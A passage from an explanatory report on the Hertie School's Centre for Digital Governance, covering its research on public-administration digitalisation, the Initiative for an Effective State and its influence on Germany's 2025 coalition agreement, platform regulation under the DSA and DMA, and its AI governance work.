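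The strands are fairly loose in practice. Some of the roughly 100 entries on the Centre for Digital Governance's publication list would be hard to place in any strand. One example is an online experiment with 922 participants, in which socially anxious applicants were much less willing to take a video job interview, although those who took one performed no worse than others.

### Did the change of director matter?

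Stockmann's appointment in 2023 seems to have changed the centre's emphasis more than its agenda. Platform regulation was already the topic of the launch panel in 2020, and in 2022 Stockmann and Lance Bennett edited a special issue of the journal *Information, Communication and Society* on technology companies and the public interest. When the Hertie School announced the handover in August 2023, before Stockmann started as director, it already listed AI, government digitalisation and social media governance as the centre's subjects and described the centre's mission in words it still uses.

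Research on administrative reform also continued afterwards, as the Initiative for an Effective State shows. The two platform projects that the school highlighted alongside it for 2024–25 may reflect Stockmann's influence, but the timing of the EU's laws could explain them equally well, since researchers could not study enforcement of the DSA and the DMA until it had begun.

### Research on government

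In 2025 Breaugh, Hammerschmid and Stockreiter published a review in *Government Information Quarterly* of research on public-private partnerships for government digitalisation. They examined how prevalent "public values" are in these partnerships. Public values are the things people expect of a public body besides low cost, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. This matters because governments rely on companies for much of their technology, and a supplier has its own reasons to care about some of these values more than others.

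They conducted a systematic review, in which researchers search for studies by fixed rules and analyse all those that qualify, so that they can't pick only the convenient ones. The findings of such a review depend on the quality and scope of the studies it covers. If earlier researchers rarely asked about fairness, for example, the review will show a gap in the literature but not whether the partnerships were unfair.

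Another study from the centre compares how local authorities in France, Germany and the United Kingdom have digitalised. The researchers found that governance is centralised and coordinated in France, fragmented across several levels in Germany, and centralised in the United Kingdom but only loosely connected to what local authorities do. All three countries rely on voluntary participation and incentives. The researchers also found that British local government was the most digitally mature, that digital maturity was medium to low in Germany and France, and that the gaps between municipalities were growing.

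The French result suggests that central coordination is not enough. German reformers often blame federalism for slow digitalisation, but the comparison supports that view less than they might expect. However, the three countries differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The centre's newer work in this strand is about "digital culture" in public administration, which is also the subject of Hammerschmid and Hustedt's project for Stiftung Mercator. A German-language working paper from 2026 sets out what the term means and how to study it. The paper treats digital culture as a way of looking at an organisation's culture while it digitalises, rather than as a separate culture or a set of digital skills. Researchers can study it at three levels: visible practices, the organisation's values, and the deeper assumptions that people rarely state.

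This makes the idea more precise, but the deepest level will be hard to measure with a survey. The paper also identifies a conflict between digital ways of working and the duties of a public authority. A digital culture may encourage officials to try out new software quickly and learn from mistakes, but they still have to follow the law and account for each decision.

Hammerschmid has also described the project's purpose in political terms. The Hertie School quoted him as wanting to "support the federal government's ambitious plans for cultural change". This is a reasonable aim for applied research, though it assumes the plans are good.

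### The Initiative for an Effective State

Four public figures founded the initiative in the summer of 2024: the media executive Julia Jäkel, the former federal ministers Thomas de Maizière and Peer Steinbrück, and Andreas Voßkuhle, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court. They asked why reforms in Germany so often fail and what conditions would let them succeed. They worked with 54 experts in seven groups, according to Stiftung Mercator. One group dealt with digital government. Others dealt with security, climate, economic competitiveness, and social affairs and education, so the initiative went well beyond the centre's usual field.

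Hammerschmid and Martin Klingst ran a small head office at the centre. The Hertie School's *Background and concept of the initiative* lists three other team members, one of them a master's student at the school.

Because Germany had voted early, the founders of the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat published an interim report with 30 recommendations, the *Zwischenbericht* (2025), on 12 March, before formal coalition talks began. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) had this report during their negotiations and concluded their agreement in the spring of 2025. The founders presented their final report on 14 July, so its recommendations cannot have been "incorporated into the coalition agreement of the new federal government", as the Hertie School claims in its annual report.

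With that correction, the claim is largely true. In the coalition agreement, the SPD's *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), the parties promise a modernisation agenda for the state and name the initiative as one whose proposals they will take up "in particular". Some of the wording is also very close to the founders'. The founders wanted law-making to become more thorough, inclusive and transparent, and every bill to include a diagram of the organisations and processes involved. The parties used the same three adjectives to describe good law-making and promised such diagrams. They also used the founders' rather unusual word *Gelingensbedingung*, a condition for success.

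The most visible result is the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation. The interim report had called for a ministry of this kind, though the four foundations behind the initiative also credit "other actors" with the idea.

Jäkel, de Maizière and colleagues (2025) wrote in their final report, *Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat*, that the coalition agreement included almost all their proposals on law-making, with some important exceptions. They had wanted the National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks the cost of new laws, to be able to halt a bill until the responsible ministry had explained itself. The coalition strengthened the council but did not give it this power. It also left out compulsory checks of each bill's effects on the climate and on social conditions. Five of the final report's 35 recommendations, including model municipalities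 for testing reforms, were new and so could not have influenced the agreement.

The school's leadership goes further in its introduction to the annual report, presenting the initiative as proof that "rigorous scholarship can directly inform policy". This is harder to accept, because there is no sign that a particular research finding from the centre changed the agreement. The centre organised the work and gave academic support, but Jäkel and colleagues state that the four of them wrote every line together, bear sole responsibility for the text, and adopted a number of proposals from other people. The coalition's negotiators also invited them to explain their ideas, and it must have helped that de Maizière belongs to the CDU and Steinbrück to the SPD.

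The founders ended the initiative in July 2025 and left the remaining work to politicians. A month earlier, the chancellor and the heads of the states had agreed to prepare a joint modernisation agenda by December that would draw on the initiative's proposals, according to Bund und Länder's *Staatsmodernisierung*. The federal government also drew up its own agenda, which the Bundestag has published, with plans for less bureaucracy, better law-making, simpler services and staff development. The centre, which hosted the initiative, is now evaluating the reforms of a ministry that the initiative had recommended creating.

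### Research on platforms

The founders had left the political misuse of social media out of their interim report because they thought it too complex. In July they added a recommendation to counter the platforms' influence on democracy, and proposed ending the platforms' exemption from liability for the content they distribute. Most of the approaches the centre's researchers study are less blunt.

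The Hertie School's *Governance of social media and digital services* distinguishes three ways of dealing with harmful content. A state can have the content deleted or blocked, regulate companies' internal procedures, or use competition law and encourage other business models. China is the centre's main example of the first approach and the EU of the second.

Stockmann and Ting Luo wrote *Governing Digital China*, which the school lists as forthcoming from Cambridge University Press. They start from what they call the digital dilemma, in which an authoritarian government wants the economic benefits of digital technology, but the same technology lets citizens exchange information and organise. They argue that the Chinese state works with technology companies in a kind of partnership, rather than simply giving them orders, both in controlling information on social media and in surveillance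 for the social credit system, which rates the conduct of people and companies.

The companies need users, so they have a commercial reason to keep their platforms lively and useful. According to Stockmann and Luo, this gives citizens some real power, which affects their trust in the political system. They conclude that China has solved the dilemma, because it gains the economic benefits while containing the threat to political stability. The argument helps explain how censorship and a thriving internet industry can coexist. Their claim about trust is the hardest to test, because people in an authoritarian state may be careful about what they tell researchers.

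In Europe, the centre has concentrated on the DSA's data-access rules. In 2023 Philipp Darius, Stockmann and colleagues published a policy brief on how researchers and Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities that enforce the DSA, could work together to oversee social media. The authorities were new, and the platforms knew far more about their own services than any regulator did, but researchers with access to the data could narrow that gap.

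A later article from the centre examines what happened when regulators began to put the rules into practice. The researchers interviewed people in Germany and Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters, and found that regulators in both countries relied on researchers as intermediaries for capacity they would otherwise have lacked. This adds to earlier scholarship, which had mostly treated technology companies as the intermediaries between the state and users. But the centre is itself involved in what it studies, and says it wants to help the DSA succeed and to build trust between officials and researchers. This makes it less likely to ask whether regulators rely on researchers too much.

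In a study of the 2020 US elections, researchers used platform data to examine 49 networks of accounts that hid their true identity for political or financial gain. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15% of the platform's active adult users in the United States. Ordinary accounts did much of the spreading by resharing the networks' posts. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. A regulator who knew this would probably pay more attention to a few large operations than to the number of fake accounts.

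Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal, the joint project with Columbia World Projects, has brought together more than 80 experts from the United States and Europe. They discuss what both sides can learn from the DSA and DMA about holding platforms accountable, moderating content and supporting research in the public interest. The project's main known result is probably the 2025 report on data access by Scott, Stockmann and colleagues. There is no public evidence that the project has changed US policy.

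The DMA Enforcement project, with the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and other partners, covers the economic side of platform regulation. It brings scholars, regulators and technologists together to study early problems in enforcing the law. In 2025 it invited papers on enforcement procedures, comparisons with rules elsewhere, and interoperability, the ability of competing services to work together. Interoperability matters for competition because few people will switch to a small messaging service if they can't use it to reach their friends on WhatsApp. No findings from the project are known as of late 2026.

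### Research on artificial intelligence

Much of Bryson's work at the centre has been about the power of technology companies. Bryson has worked with Helena Malikova, an economist in the European Commission's competition department, on ways to detect market dominance and spot emerging digital sectors. Early detection matters because a dominant company can be very hard to challenge once customers and competitors depend on it. The two taught a project course on the subject in 2021 and 2022.

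According to Bryson's CV (2025), they also published the article "Is There an AI Cold War?" together in 2021. In 2024, with Marlene Jugl and others, they published "Spamming the regulator", about a new lobbying strategy in EU competition cases. Malikova's post gives the researchers a close view of how regulators work, but it also means that one of them belongs to an institution they are studying.

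Bryson's other main subject is regulation. Bryson and Meeri Haataja wrote two articles on the EU's AI Act, in 2022 and 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating it. Bryson also published two other articles in 2023, one on what EU law contributes to the ethics of digital technology and one, with David Backovsky, on precedents for governing AI across borders. The latest journal article in the June 2025 CV is "Governing society with flexible AI", published in *Science* in 2024.

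Some of the centre's most concrete results on AI come from an experiment closer to Stockmann's field. Governments are starting to require labels on AI-generated images, and researchers wanted to know whether these labels change what people believe. They showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on the AI images, and a third saw "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the events in the pictures had happened.

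Both labels made people more sceptical of the AI images, by a modest amount (about 0.27 standard deviations). They also made people more likely to believe the unlabelled images, though this effect was only about a fifth as large. It could still matter a good deal in practice, because platforms will never label every AI image and people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

Others besides Bryson therefore contribute to the centre's AI work. Hammerschmid and Slava Jankin, then director of the Data Science Lab, also wrote a policy brief on AI in government. The Hertie School's *New Policy Brief offers ways to build data science and AI expertise* summarises their advice that public authorities should build up their own experts to ease misgivings about the technology. But these researchers come to AI through their work on platforms or public administration. The centre depends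 very heavily on Bryson for AI governance as a field of its own, and the team around her is thin. Her CV lists many short-term and part-time assistants at the school, paid mainly from the professorship's budget, and one doctoral student there for whom she is first supervisor, who started in February 2025.

The centre's AI work is mainly about regulation, accountability, market power and the effects on society. In *Ethics and policy of technology*, Bryson describes her main task at the centre as understanding how digital technology affects people's work, security, society and self-image. There is no evidence that the centre does technical research on the safety of advanced AI, such as how to make very capable systems follow their developers' intentions or keep them under control.

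Bryson has worked on related questions. In 2018, before joining the school, she and many others co-wrote a well-known report on the malicious use of AI, and since 2023 she has taken part in a UN-backed expert dialogue on AI, peace and security. She also helped run a pilot study, published in 2024, on transparency in humanoid robots. Her 2019 essay "How do we hold AI itself accountable? We can't" fits the centre's focus on law and companies. If AI can't be held accountable, responsibility has to lie with the people and companies that build and use it.
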